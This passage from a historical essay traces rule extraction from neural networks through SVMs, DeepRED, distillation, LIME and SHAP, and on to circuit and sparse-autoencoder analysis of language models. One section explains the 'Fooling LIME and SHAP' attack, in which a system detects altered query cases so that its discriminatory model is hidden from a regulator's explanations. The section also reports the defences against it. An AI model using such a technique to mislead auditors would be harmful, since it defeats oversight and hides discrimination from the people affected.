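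The count makes the decline look steeper than it was, because it leaves out recurrent networks, fuzzy rules and every kind of model other than a neural network. It therefore omits Jacobsson's review and his CrySSMEx method, both from the mid-2000s, and the work on extracting rules from support vector machines (SVMs), which had become popular for classification. An SVM separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. To classify a new case, it compares the case with selected training cases, called support vectors, and adds up the weighted similarities. This sum is about as hard to interpret as a network's weights.

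Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, presented rule extraction from SVMs as a continuation of the work on networks, with much the same motives. *Comprehensible credit scoring models using rule extraction from support vector machines* (2007) made almost the same complaint about SVMs that had been made about networks, that their opacity kept them out of medical diagnosis and credit-risk evaluation. Martens, Baesens and Van Gestel (2009) extracted rules from SVMs by active learning, in which a program chooses informative cases for the model to label, much as Trepan does.

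Some of the researchers had therefore switched to other models while continuing to work on rule extraction. In *Characterization of Symbolic Rules Embedded in Deep DIMLP Networks*, Bologna and Hayashi (2017) called rule extraction from neural networks a "fervent research topic", although they found very little work on ensembles and even less on deep networks.

### The fall of neural networks

El Mekkaoui and colleagues suggest that the decline of rule extraction may have followed a loss of interest in neural networks. Researchers had less reason to explain networks if fewer people were training them. The timing is consistent with this, since Martens and colleagues called support vector machines the state of the art for classification in 2009.

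But this can't explain the disappointment of 1999, when networks were still popular with researchers, or why extraction didn't spread along with the newer models. Ensembles of trees are also hard to read, and Trepan would have worked on them without changes.

Craven and Shavlik (1997), in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, wrote that people looking for patterns in databases seldom used neural networks, because the models were incomprehensible and took a long time to train. Rule extraction solved only the first problem. An analyst still had to train the network and then run another program to get a decision tree, when C4.5 could have built one directly from the data.

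### Whether ordinary trees were good enough

Extracting a tree from a trained model made sense only if that tree was better than one learned directly from the data. Löfström and Johansson (2005), in *Predicting the Benefit of Rule Extraction*, tested this on 27 public datasets of between 57 and 6,435 cases. They trained six kinds of model on each dataset, mostly single networks and committees of networks. For each model, they used CART, a standard tree learner, to build one tree from the recorded answers and a second from the model's answers. They repeated this 50 times with different divisions of the data, and counted a dataset as suitable for extraction if the second tree was more accurate more than half the time.

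| Models included | Suitable datasets, original inputs | Suitable datasets, inputs recoded as yes-or-no |
|---|---|---|
| Only the best model in each round | 10 of 27 | 11 of 27 |
| All six models | 6 of 27 | 7 of 27 |

(The counts are calculated from the percentages that Löfström and Johansson report.)

On most datasets, then, extraction usually did not help. An analyst would also have had trouble knowing in advance whether her dataset was an exception. When Löfström and Johansson tried to predict whether a dataset was suitable for extraction from features such as its number of cases, using only the best models, they were correct for 19 datasets with the original inputs and 20 with the recoded ones. Always predicting "unsuitable" would have been correct for 17 and 16, respectively.

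The experiment put extraction at some disadvantage, though. Ties counted against it, so an extracted tree that won 20 rounds, tied 20 and lost 10 would have been recorded as a failure. One of the six models was a CART tree, and a copy of a CART tree has little chance of beating CART, which lowers the figures in the second row. More importantly, Löfström and Johansson only relabelled existing cases, and so gave up the main advantage of having a network, which is that it can label new ones.

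Dancey (2008) came to a more favourable conclusion in *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*. His algorithms, like Trepan, make up new cases for the network to label. He tested them on 16 real datasets and reported that the extracted trees were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data, while staying faithful to the networks. The two studies are compatible if the made-up cases provide much of the benefit, but in Craven's tests they helped on only three of six problems.

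Ordinary decision trees were probably good enough for many analysts who wanted a readable model of a table of data, but they didn't help people who already relied on a network and wanted to know what it had learned. If ordinary trees were the only reason rule extraction lost ground, those people should still have adopted it.

### Special networks, missing software and few comparisons

Many rule-extraction methods required a network built or trained for the purpose. This may have limited those methods, but it can't be what held back the whole field, because Trepan worked on ordinary networks and did not become a standard tool either.

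The lack of readily available software is a more plausible explanation. Diederich, Tickle and Geva wrote in *Quo Vadis?* (2010) that after two decades of research, data-mining tools generally still did not include rule extraction from networks. Löfström and Johansson used CART as their extractor mainly because their software already included it, even though Johansson had helped develop an extraction program, G-REX. They also wanted to use the same learner on both sides of the comparison.

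Their experiment also shows the limits of this explanation. Anyone with a network and a tree learner could do simple extraction by replacing the recorded answers with the network's and running the tree learner again. Only the more elaborate methods needed new software, and companies might have added those to their tools if customers had asked. The missing software could therefore be a result of low demand as well as a cause.

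People choosing a rule-extraction method would have had trouble finding out which was best. Diederich and colleagues named the lack of evaluation techniques and of larger benchmark datasets as obstacles. For example, the main tests of MofN and Trepan on promoters used different sets of DNA sequences and different kinds of network, so nobody can rank the two methods from the published figures. Surveys didn't settle which method was best. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list seven earlier ones and describe how each classified the methods, most often by how much they use the network's internal structure. Some studies did compare methods directly, such as Baesens and colleagues' test of three methods on credit records. Still, poor comparisons would mainly lead people to choose the wrong method, so they don't explain why most people didn't use rule extraction at all.

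Diederich, who had helped write the 1995 survey that gave the field its vocabulary, criticized the extracted rules themselves in a 2008 chapter. He wrote that methods which learn from a network's outputs inherently tend to produce many rules with many conditions, and that such rule sets offer "limited or no explanation capability". He compared them to the traces of fired rules that expert systems had shown their users, which had turned out to be rigid and often unhelpful. He also said that extraction did not let engineers verify that a system met its specification, though he thought it got them about halfway there because they could compare the rules with the specification.

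The best explanation for rule extraction's lack of impact may be that it was not clearly useful to most of the people who wanted explanations. Lenders, who had to state their actual reasons, and engineers, who had to show that a system was safe, needed explanations most. Both needed rules that matched the network exactly, but such rules were often too long to read or took too much computation to extract. People who could accept approximate rules often wanted only a readable model, which they could get without a network. That left doctors and scientists who wanted a rough idea of what a particular network had learned, and hardly anybody had tested whether the rules gave them one.

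### DeepRED

Most methods that worked unit by unit assumed a single hidden layer, so they could not handle the networks with many layers that became successful in the 2010s. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen designed *DeepRED* (2016) for these deep networks, and said they knew of no earlier algorithm that anyone had explicitly tested on them.

DeepRED extends CRED, a method Sato and Tsukimoto published in 2001. It first uses C4.5 to predict the network's answer from the activations in the last hidden layer. This might give the rule "class 1 if h2 is above 0.5 and h1 is at most 0.6". DeepRED then uses C4.5 to predict, from the activations in the previous layer, whether each of these conditions is true. It repeats this step back to the inputs, then substitutes the rules into one another until they refer only to inputs.

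The number of rules can grow very quickly during substitution. Suppose every condition can be met in three ways, each requiring two conditions in the previous layer. A rule with two conditions then becomes 3² = 9 rules with four conditions each. Substituting one layer further back turns each of those into 3⁴ = 81 rules, for a total of 729. DeepRED deletes contradictory rules and repeated conditions during substitution, and it can also drop unimportant inputs before it starts.

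The researchers tried it on five networks with different settings. They stopped any run that needed more than about 10 GB of memory or 24 hours:

| Problem | Units in each layer | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, "1" or not | 784-10-5-2 | 4 of 21 |
| Letter recognition | 16-40-30-26 | 26 of 36 |
| Artificial problem I | 5-10-5-2 | 11 of 36 |
| Artificial problem II | 5-10-5-2 | 23 of 36 |
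| Parity of eight inputs | 8-8-4-4-2-2-2 | 12 of 12 |

About 46% of the runs failed, mostly because the program ran out of memory while merging rules. It finished on the handwritten digits only if it had dropped some of the pixels first. The digit network had about 7,900 weights, while AlexNet, the image classifier that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, had about 60 million.

For comparison, the researchers ran C4.5 on the training cases, labeled with the network's answers. DeepRED did better on the first artificial problem, which involves comparing one input with another, something a tree can't easily do. On the second, which suits trees, C4.5 was much more accurate and produced shorter rules.

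DeepRED's most impressive result was on parity, where the answer depends on whether the number of active inputs is odd or even. Given the network's outputs for 150 of the 256 possible inputs, it produced rules that were correct for all 256. C4.5 never did better than guessing. This shows that a network's internal structure can reveal things that a limited set of its outputs does not. But the researchers had built the parity network by hand, so its layers may have been neater than those of a trained network. C4.5 also couldn't query the network about new inputs, whereas a program like Trepan could have obtained outputs for the other 106.

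The perfect description consisted of 128 rules with eight conditions each. Together, these 1,024 conditions are equivalent to counting the active inputs and checking whether the total is odd, but a reader would have to work that out herself.

González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz later retrained deep networks to make their rules easier to extract (*Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*), much as Setiono and Liu had pruned shallow networks. Craven's objection to specially trained networks therefore applies here too.

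### Pixels and sounds

A reader would learn little from even a short, exact rule about handwritten digits. Such a rule might classify a digit as a 1 if pixel 378 is dark and pixels 371 and 385 are light. The reader could check the rule, but it would not show what overall shape the network recognizes as a 1, and it might fail if the digit were shifted slightly to the left.

Researchers had met this problem long before deep learning. Kurfess describes a study by Damper, Gunn and Gore of how networks and other learning systems distinguish voiced consonants such as "b" from unvoiced ones such as "p". The difference could be derived directly from a representation modelled on the ear's output, but not from the raw sound. Löfström and Johansson cite Craven and Shavlik's finding that networks were much better at finding genes when their inputs were three-letter codons rather than single letters of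 DNA. Codons also made the extracted rules more meaningful, since a biologist can recognise a stop codon.

In both cases, people had found useful terms for describing the data before training began. To read handwritten postcodes for the German postal service, Pfister, Behnke and Rojas similarly turned the pixels into a line drawing and compared its structure with stored prototypes. They used a neural network only for the roughly 20% of cases that this comparison could not settle. Deep networks made much of this preparation unnecessary by learning their own intermediate features from the raw signal. They were often more accurate as a result, but people no longer had a shared vocabulary for stating rules about their inputs.

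This better explains why the revival of neural networks did not bring rule extraction back to the centre of research on explaining them. It can't have caused the disappointment of the 1990s, because most of the networks in extraction experiments then took symptoms, votes or DNA as input.

### Evidence of routine use

There seems to be no well-documented case of a hospital, lender or manufacturer routinely relying on rules extracted from a neural network. Diederich and colleagues mention "significant applications", but they thought a commercial breakthrough might be some time away. The credit studies come close, because they used real lenders' records. For example, *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams* compared ways of displaying knowledge extracted from two such datasets. But these were research projects, and they do not show that a loan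 officer ever used the results. HNC sold fraud-detection networks that gave reasons for individual scores, but not a set of rules describing the whole network.

Some uses of rule extraction may have gone unrecorded. Lenders rarely publish their scoring methods, and one that extracted rules and then discarded the network would have been left with an ordinary-looking list of conditions. Outsiders would have had no reason to think a neural network had produced it.

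## From rule extraction to distillation, local explanations and circuit analysis

Few people adopted Trepan, but its basic step, training a simple model on a complicated model's outputs, later became very common. Some researchers who used this step cited Craven and Shavlik, while others credited different work. The purpose also often changed, from making a copy that people could read to making one that took little computation to run.

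### From readable copies to cheap ones

An ensemble, a group of models that vote, often predicts better than any of its members. Bagging, a popular way to build one, trains each model on a different random sample of the training cases. Even if every model is a readable tree, the combined vote of dozens of trees is hard to follow.

Domingos (1997), in *Knowledge Acquisition from Examples Via Multiple Models*, wanted a model that people could read, so he trained a rule learner to imitate an ensemble built by bagging. The ensemble labels a large number of made-up cases, and the rule learner then learns a single set of rules from these and the original cases. In tests on 26 datasets, the rules kept about 60% of bagging's gain in accuracy and were typically two to six times as complex as rules learned directly from the data.

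In *Using A Neural Network to Approximate An Ensemble of Classifiers*, Zeng and Martinez cited earlier work of the same kind by Domingos and by Craven and Shavlik. They listed storage, computing time and loss of comprehensibility as drawbacks of ensembles, but concentrated on the first two. They approximated the ensemble with a neural network, which did little to make it easier to understand.

They also changed what the copy learned from. Craven and Shavlik, like Domingos, had used only the winning class as the label. If seven of ten networks voted "yes", Zeng and Martinez used the label 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no". These are their averages over 16 datasets:

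| Model | Accuracy | Agreement with the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Single network trained on the data | 77.1% | 88.5% |
| Copy trained on the winning class | 78.1% | 91.6% |
| Copy trained on shares of the vote | 78.8% | 93.7% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 78.9% | – |

The copy trained on shares of the vote kept 94% of the ensemble's gain in accuracy and took up 81% less memory. The fidelity figures in the last column can be misleading, because a network trained without the ensemble's answers already agreed with it on 88.5% of cases. Copying added only about five percentage points.

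In 2006, Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil called this kind of imitation "model compression". Their small networks could imitate ensembles with a thousand times as many parameters. Caruana had earlier worked on the pneumonia networks.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced the name distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They credited Caruana and his collaborators with pioneering the strategy, and cited neither Domingos nor Craven and Shavlik. They suggested that people may have been slow to explore it because they equated a network's knowledge with its weights. They thought it was better to see the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a different model could also learn. Craven and Shavlik had treated networks this way in Trepan twenty years earlier.

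### Soft targets

Hinton and colleagues wanted to get more information out of each of the large network's answers. A network that sorts cases into several classes computes a number for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i, and T is a setting called the temperature, which is normally 1. Suppose a network has to recognise a handwritten 2 and its logits are 10 for "2", 4 for "3" and 1 for "7". Ignoring the other digits, the small network could learn from any of these targets:

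| Target | "2" | "3" | "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Network's probabilities, T = 1 | 0.9974 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| Network's probabilities, T = 5 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Another 2, written with a straighter stroke, might have logits of 10, 1 and 4 because it looks more like a 7. Both images have the same recorded label, and at a temperature of 1 their probabilities differ too little to have much effect on training. At a temperature of 5, the probabilities differ enough that the small network has to learn which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s. The probabilities it learns to match are called soft targets. The small network is trained at the same high temperature and then used at a temperature of 1.

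Caruana and his collaborators had avoided the problem of tiny probabilities by matching the logits. Hinton and colleagues showed that this is a special case of distillation. At a high temperature, if the logits for each case average zero, the training signal for each logit is approximately (z − v)/(NT²), where z is the small network's logit, v is the large network's and N is the number of classes. Training therefore reduces the squared difference between the two logits.

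Hinton, Vinyals and Dean tried distillation on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one made 146 errors after ordinary training, but only 74 when it also learned from the large network's soft targets, the probabilities that network assigned to each digit. In another test, they removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. After they corrected the small network's bias for that digit, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, although it had never trained on one. The soft targets for other digits had evidently carried much information about what a 3 looks like.

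The smaller network still had about 1.3 million weights, so it was no easier to read than the original. Hinton and colleagues wanted models that could serve many users quickly rather than readable ones, and distillation has mostly been used for that purpose since.

### Frosst and Hinton's soft decision tree

Frosst and Hinton (2017) used distillation to get a readable model in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*. They thought it wise to stop trying to understand a deep network through its individual hidden units. Instead, they trained a decision tree to imitate the network and proposed using the tree in its place.

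Each test in their tree works like a logistic unit whose activation is the probability of taking the right-hand branch. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities, and the tree's output is the set at the leaf most likely to be reached. Because the branch probabilities change smoothly with the weights, training can adjust all the tests at once, whereas Trepan chooses them one at a time.

| Problem | Tree trained on the data | Tree trained with a network's predictions | Network |
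|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect Four outcomes | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Letter recognition | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (ensemble) |

Distillation closed about half of the accuracy gap between the tree and the network on MNIST, but only about a sixth on letter recognition. Frosst and Hinton did not report how often the trees agreed with the networks. By Zhou's reasoning, this omission doesn't matter if the tree replaces the network, but it leaves the trees of little use for finding out what the networks had learned.

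The readability of the trees is also debatable. On MNIST, the explanation for one digit consists of eight tests with 784 weights each, or more than 6,000 numbers. But a reader can view each test's weights as a picture. In a smaller tree that Frosst and Hinton printed, one test that separates 3s from 8s checks for ink in the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. Viewing the weights this way partly solves the problem of rules about single pixels, but it doesn't help with letter recognition, where each test is a weighted sum of numerical measurements. Frosst and Hinton did not test whether other people could follow the trees.

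Their tree was built for the same reason as Trepan and trained in much the same way, but they did not cite Craven and Shavlik. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) did make the connection, citing the Trepan paper alongside Buciluă and colleagues and both of Hinton's papers.

### How LIME explains one prediction

For LIME, the debt to rule extraction is documented. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, described learning a readable model from another model's predictions as a common approach, and cited Craven and Shavlik for it. They objected that such a copy has to describe the whole model, which makes it hard to be faithful near any particular case. LIME therefore explains one prediction at a time:

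1. It describes the case as a list of components that can be present or absent, such as the words in a document or the patches of an image.
2. It removes random selections of components and runs the model on each altered case.
3. It gives each altered case a weight that falls as its distance D from the original grows, usually exp(−D²/σ²).
4. It fits a linear model to the weighted answers, using only a few components.

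Formally, LIME chooses the explanation g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the model being explained, z runs over the altered cases, π(z) is the weight of each one and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In most of their examples, Ω simply rules out any explanation with more than a fixed number of components, such as ten.

The loan applicant with a missed payment and a nearly full card shows what the weighting does. She scored 55 with both, and would have scored 60 with either one alone and 100 with neither. Suppose that LIME tries each of the four combinations once:

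| Weight of cases with one change | Weight of the case with two changes | Points each attribute appears to cost |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Closer still to 0 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 1/16 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 22.5 |

LIME's answer therefore depends heavily on what "near this case" means. With the smallest weights, LIME gives the same answer as removing one attribute at a time. With equal weights, it gives the same 22.5 points as the averaging behind SHAP. With the middle setting, the fitted line gives an applicant with neither attribute a score of about 73, while the network gives her 100. Ribeiro and colleagues recognised that a linear explanation may not be faithful if the model is far from linear even near the case. They suggested measuring how well the line fits the altered cases and showing this to the user.

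Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested the faithfulness of LIME's explanations on readable models, so they knew which words each model used. Each model used at most ten words for any one product review, and LIME found more than 90% of them. This is good evidence that LIME can pick out the right features, but it does not establish that their weights are right, or that LIME works as well on a model nobody can read.

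Unlike most researchers on rule extraction in the 1990s, Ribeiro and colleagues tested their explanations on people. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using pictures in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After LIME highlighted the parts of each image that mattered to the prediction, only 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment was small and the fault was easy to see, but the pneumonia team had feared this kind of fault.

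### Trepan and LIME compared

| | Trepan | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The whole model | One prediction |
| Queries | Made-up cases resembling the training data, with at least 1,000 cases for each test | Altered versions of one case, 15,000 in the main experiments |
| What it learns from | The model's class | Usually the model's probability |
| Result | A tree with m-of-n tests | A short list of weighted features |
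| Reported fidelity | Agreement on 85.7% to 95.9% of real test cases | Over 90% of the important features found |

The fidelity figures measure different things, so they do not show which method is more faithful. LIME's task is easier, because a model can be very complicated overall and still be roughly linear close to one case. But its user has to choose the right case. LIME might show a doctor that a model counted asthma in a patient's favour, but only if she used it on a patient with asthma.

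Ribeiro and colleagues addressed this with SP-LIME, which picks a small set of cases whose explanations cover as many important features as possible without repeating each other. They tested it by asking people recruited online to choose between two text classifiers. One was right on 94.0% of its original test documents but only 57.3% of pages from other websites, and the other scored 88.6% and 69.0%. The explanations helped most people choose the classifier that did better on the new pages, and more people chose it when SP-LIME selected the cases than when the cases were random. But SP-LIME gives extra weight to features that matter in many explanations, so it may leave out a feature that matters only for a rare group of patients.

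### Hiding discrimination from LIME and SHAP

Many of LIME's altered cases could not occur in real life, a weakness it shares with Trepan. Unrealistic cases had made Trepan's trees for telephone faults less faithful. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how somebody could deliberately exploit such cases.

Suppose a lender wants to use a discriminatory model, and a regulator can run the lender's system but not see its code. The lender adds a second, harmless model and a detector that distinguishes real applications from altered ones. The system uses the discriminatory model for applications that look real and the harmless one for those that look altered. The regulator's explanation comes mostly from altered applications, so it describes the harmless model, while real applicants still face discrimination.

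Slack and colleagues tried this with models whose decisions depended only on one sensitive feature. The feature was race for the COMPAS defendants, the population's racial make-up for a set of American communities, and sex for the 1,000 German credit applicants whose records Baesens and colleagues had also used. The harmless model relied on one unrelated feature.

| Records | Cases in which the attack fooled LIME | Cases in which the attack fooled SHAP | Real decisions that stayed the same in the attack on SHAP |
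|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

"Fooled" here means that the sensitive feature no longer ranked as the most important. The attack on LIME was nearly perfect, since it also left every discriminatory decision on the test cases unchanged. The attack on SHAP was less successful. In up to a quarter of real cases, the system's decision differed from the discriminatory model's, presumably because the detector mistook a real case for an altered one.

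The attack also needed a reasonably accurate detector, and a system built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so the lender would have to guess which method the regulator would use. The regulator could also test the explanations against decisions about real applicants, which an explanation based on an irrelevant feature would predict badly. Craven and Shavlik measured Trepan's fidelity on real cases, which would probably have exposed such a system. The check that Ribeiro and colleagues suggested for LIME uses the altered cases and would not have exposed it.

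Rudin had warned that a separate explanation can be wrong without its reader knowing, and this attack lets someone cause that deliberately. One defence is to make the altered cases more realistic, so that a detector has more trouble telling them from real ones. In 2021, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja replaced the sampling in these methods with generators that learn how the features depend on one another. Craven had suggested much the same remedy for Trepan in 1996, which was to draw its cases from a Bayesian network. Researchers were still working on defences in 2025, when *SHLIME* studied the same attack on COMPAS.

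### Features and circuits in language models

Other researchers look inside the network, as those who worked on decompositional methods did. They mostly study language models, networks trained to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. Nearly all of these are transformers, in which components called attention heads pass information from earlier words to later ones.

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and grouped them by function into seven types. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others reduce the attention that later heads pay to the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. When they removed the other heads'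 normal contributions, the circuit kept about 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

Describing a network one component at a time had failed in the 1990s when a concept was spread over many units. Researchers now try to find such concepts first. A sparse autoencoder, the best-known tool for this, is a second network that approximates a layer's activations as a sum:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

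Here h is the list of the layer's activations, and each d is a fixed pattern across its units, called a feature. Training makes nearly all of the amounts a zero for any one text, so only a few features are active. In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic broke a layer of 512 units in a small language model into about 4,000 features. Many were much easier to interpret than the units. For example, one was active on DNA sequences and another on legal language.

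This is an advance on methods such as MofN, which could only write rules about a network's existing units. The other important change is how researchers test explanations. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas that were active between the question and the answer "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is evidence that the model uses the Texas features to reach its answer, which a fidelity score could not have shown.

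Intervention had a partial precedent in MofN, which set groups of weights to zero and checked whether the answer changed. The purpose was to shorten the rules, not to test an explanation of how the network worked.

The older difficulties have also come back. The sum of features only approximates the activations. When Anthropic's researchers replaced parts of a smaller language model with learned features, the new model chose the same next word as the original only about half the time. This is well below Trepan's fidelity, though choosing among thousands of words is much harder than choosing between two diagnoses. The researchers reported that their method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

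Features do not come with names either, so a person or another language model usually looks at the texts that make a feature most active and suggests a label. This is easier than naming hidden unit 7 in a network trained on DNA, but the label can still be wrong or too narrow. The numbers are also much larger, with about 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest circuit that explains a behaviour can be computationally hard.

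This research resembles decompositional rule extraction, but it is harder to show a direct influence. Chris Olah and colleagues popularised the term "circuits" in 2020 through their work on image networks. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) combines ideas from both fields. Its algorithms turn a network into an explicit decision tree, as Trepan does, but they also use the network's internal activations. They rely on the hypothesis that networks represent features linearly, which means roughly that a feature can be computed as a weighted sum of activations. The paper shows that if this holds and a small tree can express what the network does, the tree can be found efficiently. This gives some theoretical support for using a network's internals, which had helped DeepRED with parity, but it does not show that large language models can be turned into small trees.

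### Rules extracted from transformers

Some researchers have gone back to turning networks into rules and programs. In 2023, Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen trained transformers under constraints that let them convert each one automatically into a readable program. The programs handled small tasks such as sorting a list. Like Blasig's method, theirs works only on models trained for the purpose.

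Friedman, Wettig, Chen and Adithya Bhaskar tackled an existing model, GPT-2 small, in 2025. They first used sparse autoencoders to find features in the outputs of its attention layers, and then looked for rules that predicted when each feature would be active. They described three kinds of rule:

- A skip-gram rule requires one word to appear somewhere before another. For example, the name of a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely.
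- An absence rule blocks this effect. If the city is Montreal, "English" does not become more likely.
- A counting rule depends on how often a word has appeared, or on whether it has appeared more often than another word.

These closely resemble the rules that researchers extracted in the 1990s. The first is like a conjunctive rule, the second adds a "not" condition, and the third counts conditions much as an m-of-n rule does. People who name features from examples can miss absence rules. Somebody who looks only at texts where a feature is active will see many Canadian cities and may never notice that Montreal switches it off. More than a quarter of the features in the model's first layer had absence rules.

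For most features in GPT-2 small, about 100 skip-gram rules were enough for a good description. At ten seconds per rule, a person could read the rules for one feature in about 17 minutes, but reading those for a thousand features would take about 280 hours. GPT-2 small is also tiny compared with the language models of 2026.
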